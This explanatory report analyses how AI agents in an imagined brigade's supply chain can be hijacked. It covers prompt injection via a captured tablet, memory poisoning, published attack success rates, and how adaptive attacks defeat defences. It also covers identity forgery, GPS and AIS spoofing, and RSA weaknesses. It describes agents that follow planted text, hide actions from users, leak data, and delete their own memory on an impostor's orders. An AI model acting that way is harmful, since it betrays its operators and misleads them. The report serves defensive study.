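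Nothing in this calculation reserves some tokens for commands and others for information. Developers do insert markers to show where a retrieved document begins, and they train models to give the standing instructions priority. The training makes it less likely that a model will follow orders in a document, but it cannot rule this out, because the document and the standing instructions feed the same calculation. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls this the latest version of an age-old security problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. (CAISI is the current name of the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST.)

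Databases had the same problem, and programmers have largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a database command into a website field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and one would be hard to design, because a useful agent has to act on some of what it reads. If a supply request says that the main gate is blocked and trucks should use the east gate, the planning agent should comply. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what authority they had, and in an attack the model has to judge this from text the attacker helped write.

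### One report's route through the brigade

Suppose the enemy captures a truck with its tablet still logged in. Drivers use these tablets to report delays, and the form has a box for remarks. The enemy reports a flat tyre and, in the remarks box, writes a passage that imitates a planning rule from a higher headquarters. The rule favours the southern road, where the enemy is waiting.

1. The report arrives with a valid signature, because the tablet holds a valid key. The fusion agent checks the time and position and files it.
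2. The officer asks for a fuel plan. The planning agent searches for recent reports about trucks and roads, and its software copies the flat-tyre report, remarks included, into the model's text.
3. The model treats the passage as a rule and ranks the southern road above the northern bridge.
4. The model writes a proposal with a sensible reason for the choice. The passage also contained an instruction to keep quiet about the rule, so the proposal omits it.
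5. The officer sees on the map that the southern road is open, and approves. The dispatch agent finds a genuine approval and signs the order.

The hostile text changes what the agent does with all its other information, even if the map is completely accurate. The captured camera gave the brigade false information about only one bridge.

The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The planning agent can only make proposals. If the brigade also let it message units to clarify their requests, hostile text in the same remarks box could make it send the brigade's fuel levels to an address the enemy controls.

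### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A company sold time on a shared computer, where customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can execute. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

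A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's compiler had some authority from the company and some from the customer, and had no way to distinguish which it was using. He recommended "capabilities", unforgeable tokens that identify a file and carry the right to use it. To direct the compiler to the billing file, a customer would have needed to supply a token for that file, which the customer would not have had.

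The planning agent is a deputy of this kind. It can propose the brigade's routes and read its fuel levels, and the enemy has no right to do either. The agent is also easier to confuse than the compiler, because any sentence it reads may carry an attack, while the compiler's only vulnerable input was the file name. Ordinary access control does not help much, because it checks the agent's permissions, and the agent is permitted to do these things. Least privilege, which gives a program only the access its present task needs, limits the damage but does not make the agent harder to confuse.

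### How one injection can last

Many agents keep notes between sessions. The planning agent might record that a certain bridge cannot take loaded tankers, so nobody has to tell it again. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information or hostile instructions in these notes. If the flat-tyre report causes the agent to save the false rule, the rule returns in every later session, even after somebody deletes the report.

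Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warn in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that an injection can establish a lasting compromise through any storage an agent can write to and later read. They add that the compromise can last indefinitely if the storage outlives a single deployment of the agent.

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The Mac app then sent the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI closed the route used to send the data out.

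A poisoned note may also not show where it came from. The false rule came from a truck's tablet, but in the notes it looks like the agent's own conclusion, so a later check may trust it. Restarting the agent does not remove the rule. The brigade would have to restore the notes to an earlier state, which requires knowing when the poisoning happened and discards whatever the agent has correctly learned since. Recording the source of every note would make the cleanup much easier. If several agents share a memory, one injection may reach all of them.

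Researchers have demonstrated attacks on agents' memory more often than they have studied the consequences. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and published code, data or other materials. Attacks on memory were among the most common, mostly against single agents. Researchers gave less attention to threats that persist or unfold over a long period, which a planning agent running for a whole campaign would face.

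### What the tests measured

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published tests of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous October. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office environments from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters hostile text while performing a legitimate task. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in environments they were not designed for.

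The model is obsolete, so neither percentage describes a current product. The difference still matters, because a supplier who tested the model only with old attacks would have reported the 11%.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger test, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, using 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Indirect attacks, which reach the agent through material it reads, such as documents, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the goal was a prohibited action rather than a prohibited statement or leak, the rates were 36.8%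 and 4.2%.

Participants chose their own targets and methods, so these percentages do not isolate the effect of the route. The models are now outdated, but the competition showed that the weakness was common to the whole industry.

The main published figures from 2026 come from a successor competition. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 41 scenarios, using only indirect attacks. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. In one, an email-sorting agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline.

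The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An enemy outside the brigade's network would usually know much less, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But the attackers could not adapt to the agent's response within a conversation, which a patient enemy might do.

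Attacks also carried over from one model to another. When the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This weakens the case for buying from several suppliers to gain safety, because an enemy can practise on the best model it can obtain and expect the successful attacks to work on weaker ones.

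Some newer models are much safer than their predecessors, but a newer model is not necessarily safer. The replayed attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's resistance, since nobody had designed the attacks for it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that resistance to hijacking did not consistently follow general capability, so a buyer cannot infer it from a model's other scores.

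The range from 0.5% to 8.5% is also out of date. The paper appeared in March 2026, but it tested models from 2025 that their makers have since replaced. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the company Reflection published in November for its own model, Gray Swan ran further rounds through August 2026. Gray Swan also organised a three-week bounty for attacks on complete commercial agents. Anyone choosing a model in December 2026 should ask for its results in those later rounds and the number of attempts behind them.

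### Why a low rate is not enough

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an enemy can send more than one message. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts (k) | p = 0.5% | p = 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 59% |
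| 100 | 39% | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | more than 99.9% |

At the lower rate, an enemy who can get the planning agent to read 20 hostile messages a day would still have an even chance of success within a week.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are neither. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks 25 times on five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, and repeating an attack that almost never works does little to raise the success rate.

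Claude Opus 4.5's results were similarly uneven. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scored scenarios. If they had spread these evenly and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack. In fact, 24 had none. The model's weaknesses were concentrated in certain situations, so a brigade faces a higher risk than the average suggests if its planning agent works in a situation like one of the other 13 scenarios, and a lower risk if not.

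Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they can copy attacks that have already worked. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The formula is still good enough to show why a defender should ask how many attempts an enemy can make and whether anybody would notice the failed ones.

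### Testing the defences

Most published defences seemed highly effective until researchers tested them against strong attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two mainly addressed jailbreaks, and the rest addressed prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Some came from automated searches that kept and varied the most successful attacks, and others came from a competition with more than 500 human participants.

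| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter looks for hostile text | Above 90% |
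| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a fixed set of test cases, the first two defences had kept the attack success rate to as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had kept it to 2%. The team compared methods on a selected group of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

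Filters fail partly because successful attacks often look harmless. Many of the hostile texts in the study read like routine office procedures, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop legitimate messages. The brigade has the same problem because its planning agent receives genuine rules from higher headquarters, and an attacker can write a false rule in the same style. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

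Marking the boundaries between trusted and untrusted text, or training the model to respect them, fails for a related reason. The model still processes both kinds of text together. Most of the successful attacks on StruQ, a defense of this kind, imitated the trusted text.

The large differences between models in the study by Dziemian and colleagues suggest that good training makes attacks considerably harder. The 96% for MetaSecAlign and the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 measure different things. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and tested whether they eventually beat the defence, while Dziemian and colleagues counted every failed attempt by every participant. Training does not make attacks impossible, and an enemy state has the resources to make many attempts.

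The adaptive attackers had advantages that a real enemy may lack. They could query the defended system repeatedly, and in the tests of filters they saw the filter's confidence score each time. A brigade might notice if an enemy sent it thousands of odd reports. But if the brigade uses a commercial model with a published filter, the enemy can practise on its own copy of both and send only the attack that works.

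Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile text and design the system to limit the harm. The best-known design is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by Debenedetti and colleagues. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the retrieved documents and extracts the facts the plan asks for, but it has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, labels each piece of information with its source, and checks every action against rules about what that information may influence. These labels are closely related to Hardy's capabilities.

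In the brigade, the plan might be to fetch the fuel levels and the state of both roads, compare the routes and show the officer a proposal. The remarks in the flat-tyre report could not add a step that sends fuel levels to an outsider, because the plan existed before any software opened the report. Even if the second model followed the hostile passage, it could only return a wrong answer to the question it was asked.

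CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee in force, a moderate drop from the 84% completed by an undefended agent. Office chores are a favourable test, though, because a user can often specify the steps in advance. A supply planner has to change its plan when a report arrives that the bridge is down, and each time a system lets untrusted information change the plan, it loses some of the protection. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they require the officer to approve too many requests, the officer may start approving them without reading.

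Some attacks still work when the plan is fixed. Hayum and colleagues note that an attacker can manipulate the data that passes between secure steps. A hostile report could make the second model output that the northern bridge is closed, and the system, following its plan correctly, would then choose the southern road. A summary can also mislead without triggering any forbidden action, and information may leak indirectly, for example through the number of times the system performs a visible operation. CaMeL protects well against theft and unauthorised commands, but much less well against bad advice, which is the most dangerous thing the planning agent can produce.

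### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest known theft involving a company's own AI tool. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

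Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. In September, they lured a second employee into a fake job interview, where a supposed coding test infected a work computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines, one of which held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to reach the service that signs transactions.

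Accounts differ on how much the AI tool mattered. The day after the theft, before Binance had published its findings, experts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that AI had played a part. Binance's report of 3 November listed compromised internal AI tooling among the attackers' techniques. In The Block's *CZ calls for crypto security alliance as AI-driven attacks accelerate* (2026), Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao argued more generally that AI is speeding up attacks and that companies must use more of it to defend themselves.

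Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees with the emphasis on attackers' AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the victim's AI was the only new element and that the other steps were classic: "None of it required a model." On the published facts, his argument is stronger, because fake recruiters, malicious files and over-generous permissions all worked before language models existed.

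It is less clear whether anyone hijacked the tool with hostile text. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) reports that Binance did not say in its initial findings which function of the tool the attackers abused. They may have injected instructions or simply used the tool as the infected computer's owner could. The case therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that an internal AI tool can give an intruder a path from one employee's machine to another's. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

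The final step more closely resembles Hardy's compiler. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the day after the theft, said there was no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attackers did not need one, because they could send requests to the signing service, which had the authority to sign. Binance had divided control of its keys among several parties, as the brigade might do with its dispatch key, but that did not stop the theft, and according to Mynavi News it slowed the response. The attackers had obtained a standing permission to move funds from one wallet, and no single key holder could cancel it at once. Binance revoked it about four hours after large transfers had left five of its wallets.

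### What is missing from the evidence

There is no public evidence from classified military systems. The competitions and AgentDojo simulate shops, offices and software projects, and Binance is a private company. Hayum and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which an adversary plants a file on a server to hijack an agent into sending out classified information.

The civilian rates could be too high or too low for military systems. A closed network gives outsiders fewer chances to insert text, and most people with access to it don't want to attack it. But a careless user can paste in a document from elsewhere, and intelligence work often involves reading what the enemy has written. An agent that summarises captured documents or intercepted messages has to read hostile text to do its job, so its operators cannot protect it by restricting it to friendly sources.

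## How can agents detect forged identities and false data?

The captured camera and tablet both sent reports with valid signatures to the brigade. The software checked the signatures correctly, but the reports still misled the planning agent. A recipient needs to know who sent a message, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether it is true. People often treat a "verified" message as if the check had covered all three.

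### What a signature proves

Signing works for messages as it does for code. If an enemy changes one digit of a signed fuel report, the signature check fails. If the check succeeds, somebody who had the sender's private key signed that exact message.

A valid signature settles the first two questions, provided the sender has kept the key secret. It doesn't settle the third, because an honest driver can misread a gauge and send a false report with a valid signature. An agent can test whether a report is true only by comparing it with other evidence. Signatures are still worth having, because without them anyone with a suitable radio could pose as any truck in the brigade.

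### Giving each agent an identity

An agent has no face or fingerprint to check, and an administrator can start fifty identical copies of it in a minute, so each running copy needs its own credential. This is usually a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted office (the certificate authority) that a public key belongs to a particular holder. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SPIFFE, an open framework that gives running programs certificates or signed tokens. Each program's name looks like a web address, with the organisation's domain first. The survey also covers advice to keep a central register that names a human or organisational owner for every agent.

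For everyday use, the agent exchanges its certificate for a token, a signed pass that expires within minutes or hours. The short lifetime gives a thief little time to use a copied token, but a thief who copies the private key behind the certificate can keep obtaining new tokens until somebody notices.

Attestation adds evidence about the software. When the headquarters server starts, a security chip records fingerprints of the programs it loads. Another machine can then send the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with a key that never leaves the chip, and the other machine compares the fingerprints with an approved list. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an earlier answer that matched the list.

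An attestation result covers only what the chip measured, possibly hours earlier. Software can change after that measurement, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats an agent that swaps in an altered model while running. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, attestation of the brigade's server does not verify the model. The captured camera would also pass attestation, because nobody had changed its software.

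### Recording who authorised whom

Many agents currently log in as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation because the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. If the planning agent logs in as the supply officer and requests the ammunition records, the log shows that the officer requested them.

The alternative is a token that names both the person who delegated the authority and the agent that is using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets out one design. The user has an identity token and so does the agent. The user signs a third token, which contains fingerprints of the other two, the limits of the task, and an expiry time or an address where a service can check for cancellation. In the brigade, this token might state that the supply officer authorises this copy of the planning agent to read fuel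 reports and propose routes until 06:00. (How much authority such a token should carry is a separate question.)

When one agent passes work to another, each adds a signed link to a chain, so the dispatch agent can trace an order back to a person. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in the chain undermines the checks on every agent after it. This is a serious problem for a coalition, where one ally's old logistics system may be unable to sign anything.

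Even a complete chain would not have exposed the false rule in the flat-tyre report, because a real officer had authorised the planning agent.

### Stolen and shared keys

All of these credentials fail if the enemy has the right key. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to make their own access tokens and read the email of American officials, including the commerce secretary. Microsoft's servers accepted the tokens because the signatures were genuine. The State Department detected the hackers by their behaviour, which left unusual entries in its mail logs. Stealing a certificate authority's key is equally serious, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) notes that a compromised authority lets attackers pose as trusted agents.

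If the brigade's six tanker trucks share one key, the brigade cannot tell from the log which truck sent a report, even if no one has stolen the key. An enemy who captures one truck can pose as any of them, and the brigade cannot cancel the stolen key without cutting off the other five. Separate keys take more work to manage, but an enemy who captures one truck can then pose only as that truck, and the brigade can cancel its key without cutting off the others.

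One protection is to keep keys away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a separate program holds the credentials, checks each request and carries out the permitted operation itself. Hostile text cannot make an agent reveal a key it has never had, but it can still make the agent request a harmful operation that the rules permit. The Binance thieves used the exchange's signing service in much the same way.

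### An agent that trusted a display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) documents what happens when an agent has to judge identity from what it reads. In this laboratory study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break language-model agents that had email accounts, long-term memory, control of their own virtual machines, and access to the chat service Discord.

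One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Someone else repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and it refused. That person then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again, because Discord gives every account a permanent ID number and the number had not changed.

The impostor then opened a new private channel. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the display name as genuine. On the impostor's instructions, Ash deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and records of its dealings with people. It also changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

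This was one attack on one agent, so it gives no success rate, and the researchers had deliberately given their agents very broad powers. The ID number was available in both channels, but the model used it in only one. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, but note that this works only on platforms that have such an ID. It would be more reliable to have ordinary software check for a cryptographic credential before a request reaches the model and refuse privileged commands that lack one, so that the model doesn't have to judge whether a message sounds like the owner.

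NIST is working on guidance but has so far published mostly questions. In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether to tie its identity to particular hardware, and how to issue and revoke its keys. They propose building on existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act for a user on another. The project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. According to the abstract of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

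### False positions

Identity checks cannot detect a false signal received by a genuine sensor. Satellite navigation is the most common case. A receiver measures when radio signals arrive from at least four satellites and calculates its position from the differences. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond can move the calculated position by hundreds of metres. The signals travel some 20,000 kilometres and are extremely weak on arrival, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing).

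On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Maritime analysts blamed interference with the ship's satellite navigation. Tracking data had shown the ship jumping to places it could not have reached.

Signing satellite signals helps only partly. In July 2025, Europe's Galileo system began an operational service that lets civilian receivers check that navigation data came from Galileo and that nobody altered it. An enemy can still record the genuine signal and rebroadcast it slightly late. The signature remains valid because the data is unchanged, but the delay shifts the position the receiver calculates.

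False ship-tracking reports are easier to make. Most large ships carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position and course to prevent collisions. The broadcasts are not digitally signed. In the weeks before US forces seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela on 10 December 2025, its AIS signal placed it near Guyana, while satellite photographs showed it at a Venezuelan oil terminal. False reports can also come from someone other than the ship's crew. In June 2021, AIS data showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate sailing up to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa, where they stayed all night.

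A planning agent can't check a reported position against its surroundings, as a navigator can on seeing land where the screen shows open water. It receives a line of text with a truck's number, coordinates and a time. Any warning signs, such as an oddly strong signal or a sudden jump in the receiver's clock, have usually been lost by then. If an enemy's transmitter makes two tankers on the northern road appear forty kilometres to the south, the agent will probably recalculate their arrival times and propose sending two more, and the officer's map will show the same false positions.

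Ordinary software can catch crude spoofing before the data reaches the model. For example, a simple speed limit rejects a report that a truck moved forty kilometres in a minute. An enemy can evade this check by moving the false position slowly. At one metre per second, the error reaches 3.6 kilometres in an hour without any visible jump. Detecting this drift requires a source that the enemy's transmitter does not affect, such as the truck's odometer, a roadside camera or a call to the driver. The receiver should also send its own warnings, such as "position doubtful", to the planning agent with the coordinates.

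### Counting reports without counting them twice

Comparing sources works only if they are really separate, and Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. The rule is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another.

Suppose an unidentified column of vehicles approaches the brigade's fuel depot. In the past, 5% of such columns have been hostile, which is odds of 1 to 19. A sensor agent reports "hostile", and it is ten times as likely to report this for a hostile column as for a harmless one. The odds become 10 to 19, so the probability that the column is hostile is 10/29, or about 34%. Even with a good sensor, roughly two in three "hostile" reports are false, because hostile columns are rare.

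A second sensor, with its own camera on another hill, also reports "hostile". If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds rise tenfold again, to 100 to 19, a probability of 100/119, or about 84%.

Suppose the second message is only a relayed copy of the first. The relaying agent would have passed on the report whether or not the column was hostile, so the copy is equally likely in both cases. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds stay at 10 to 19 and the probability stays at 34%.

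A recipient often does not know whether a message is a copy. Suppose each sensor reports "hostile" for 80% of hostile columns and 8% of harmless ones, and there is an even chance that the second message repeats the first. After one "hostile" report, the probability of a second is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the column is hostile and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.54 if it is harmless, a ratio of only about 1.7.

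| What the fusion agent has | Odds of hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| Two independent reports | 100 to 19 | 84% |
| One report and a relayed copy | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| One report and a message with an even chance of being a copy | 16.7 to 19 | 47% |

People make this mistake too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American military intelligence circulated almost a hundred reports from one defector, code-named Curveball, about mobile biological-weapons plants that he had made up.

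Networks of agents can repeat the error in seconds. Suppose the fusion agent reports a possible hostile column to the planning agent. The planning agent's proposal refers to "the hostile column", and a third agent posts a summary of the proposal where the fusion agent looks for reports. If the fusion agent treats each version as new evidence, its estimate rises from 34% to 84% and then to 98%, although nobody has looked at the column again. Language models make the repeats harder to recognise because they reword what they pass on, and they may also drop words such as "possible".

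Agents should count observations instead of messages, so that they don't mistake one observation repeated in several messages for several observations. Every claim should carry the identifier of the observation it came from, and a summary should carry the identifiers of everything it used. The military data link Link 16 also limits duplicate reports. Under its rules on reporting responsibility, normally only the unit with the best data on a contact reports it.

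Identifiers do not reveal every hidden connection between agents. One attacker may run many agents with valid identities, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* calls a Sybil swarm, and each can submit what looks like a separate observation. Honest agents can also share a cause of error. Two trucks near the same spoofing transmitter will both report false positions, and two agents built on the same language model may misread a blurred photograph in the same way. Both problems also weaken voting among agents. A second report is most useful when it comes from a different kind of sensor, in a different place, with different software.

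### The mathematics underneath the signatures

Everything so far assumes that an enemy cannot forge a signature without the private key. For RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, this assumption relies mainly on the difficulty of factoring. Two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product, and the difficulty grows with the product's length in bits.

The public record for factoring RSA's old challenge numbers stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used a known method, and AI coding agents helped adapt and tune existing software for graphics processors. Lu put the computing cost at about $414,000. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After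 RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number and warned that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre fleets of graphics processors.

Researchers in San Diego and France found a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring, but it requires a very large number of queries to a device that applies the key to any number it receives. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) estimates that the computation for a 1024-bit key would take one processor core about 1,380 years, compared with at least 500,000 core-years for factoring. Common signature formats add fixed padding before signing, which makes the attack impractical against them, but some hardware that stores keys accepts unpadded numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA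 cryptography* lists smart cards, security modules and code-signing systems among the equipment that may be exposed.

*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents have since found that the padding itself stops protecting a signature when the attacker controls about half or more of the block being signed. For 1024-bit keys, their method improved on the best known attack 1,600-fold. The agents also reduced the average work needed to factor each additional 1024-bit key thirtyfold when an attacker targets many at once, which would help an enemy facing thousands of identical radios.

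None of this breaks the 2048-bit keys now in general use, and NIST told US agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys by the end of 2013. But military equipment stays in service for decades, and some of it checks software updates against a key fixed in the hardware. An enemy who breaks such a key can sign a false update, and the device will install it.

In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot tell which signatures are affected or how badly. They reported that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.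 Both companies now intend to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

On 2 December the National Security Agency, which sets the rules for protecting classified systems, also told owners of military systems to speed up the change to quantum-resistant cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The agency gave priority to security chips and the signatures on built-in software, because these may be impossible to update after purchase. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency wants owners to isolate and monitor any system that cannot be fixed quickly. In conference slides from March, Stern (2026) gave 2027 as the planned date for a quantum-resistant root in the US military's certificate system. The root is the key that vouches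 for all the others, which will also need to be replaced.

The new standards may need replacing in turn. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them. MeriTalk reports that experts consider the attack far from breaking either standard in practice, but still advise building equipment whose algorithms can be changed quickly. A sensor with a small, ten-year-old processor may not be able to support such changes.

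### When the link is down

Suppose the brigade learns that the enemy has captured a truck with a tablet inside. The certificate authority revokes the tablet's certificate and adds it to a signed list of cancelled certificates, which every other device must then receive. If the enemy jams the radio, devices that miss the update will keep accepting the captured tablet, so an enemy who has just captured a device has a good reason to start jamming.

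If a device cannot check whether a certificate has been revoked, its two simple options are to accept the certificate, which lets in a captured tablet, or to refuse it, which lets the enemy shut down supply just by jamming communications.

Short-lived credentials remove the need for a revocation list because stolen ones soon expire, but any lifetime involves a trade-off between security and availability. With twelve-hour credentials, an enemy who captures a tablet one hour after renewal can use it for eleven more hours, while a day of jamming locks out every legitimate truck because none can renew. One-hour credentials shorten the enemy's access, but a hill that blocks the signal could then lock out a whole convoy. Loading a week of future credentials onto each tablet keeps the trucks working, but it also gives the enemy a week of credentials with each captured tablet.

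A device also relies on its clock to tell whether a token has expired. Many devices set their clocks by satellite navigation signals, so an enemy who spoofs those signals may be able to turn the clock back and make the device accept an expired token. A device therefore needs a second clock that cannot be set back.

A better approach is to make checks stricter when more is at stake. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes testing how fresh the evidence of an agent's status is each time someone relies on the agent's authority. The brigade could accept a routine fuel reading from a tablet whose status was last confirmed two days ago, but require confirmation within the past hour before a report can redirect a convoy. Signed status lists can also travel by any route, including on a memory stick carried by a motorcyclist, because the signature exposes any tampering. Each list needs a number and a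 date so that the recipient can tell when a newer one is overdue. If none arrives and the decision is urgent, the convoy's driver can stop at the last checkpoint and ask someone who has seen the road.

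## What should a network do when one of its agents is compromised?

When the brigade learns that the enemy has captured a truck's tablet, it can cancel the tablet's key and lose very little. But some hosts relay messages for units that have no other link, and others run agents that the whole brigade relies on. Switching off one of these hosts when it is compromised can do more damage than the enemy has done with it.

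### Ignore, route around or remove

Artz, Peysakhov and Regli (2003), in *Network Meta-Reasoning for Information Assurance in Mobile Agent Systems*, called this the compromised-host problem. They studied ad hoc wireless networks, in which hosts relay each other's traffic without fixed base stations. Once the network has identified an intruder, its agents can ignore the compromise and keep using the host, reroute messages around it, or tell their own hosts to remove it from the network. Keeping the host may disclose information to the enemy, but removing it may slow or split the network.

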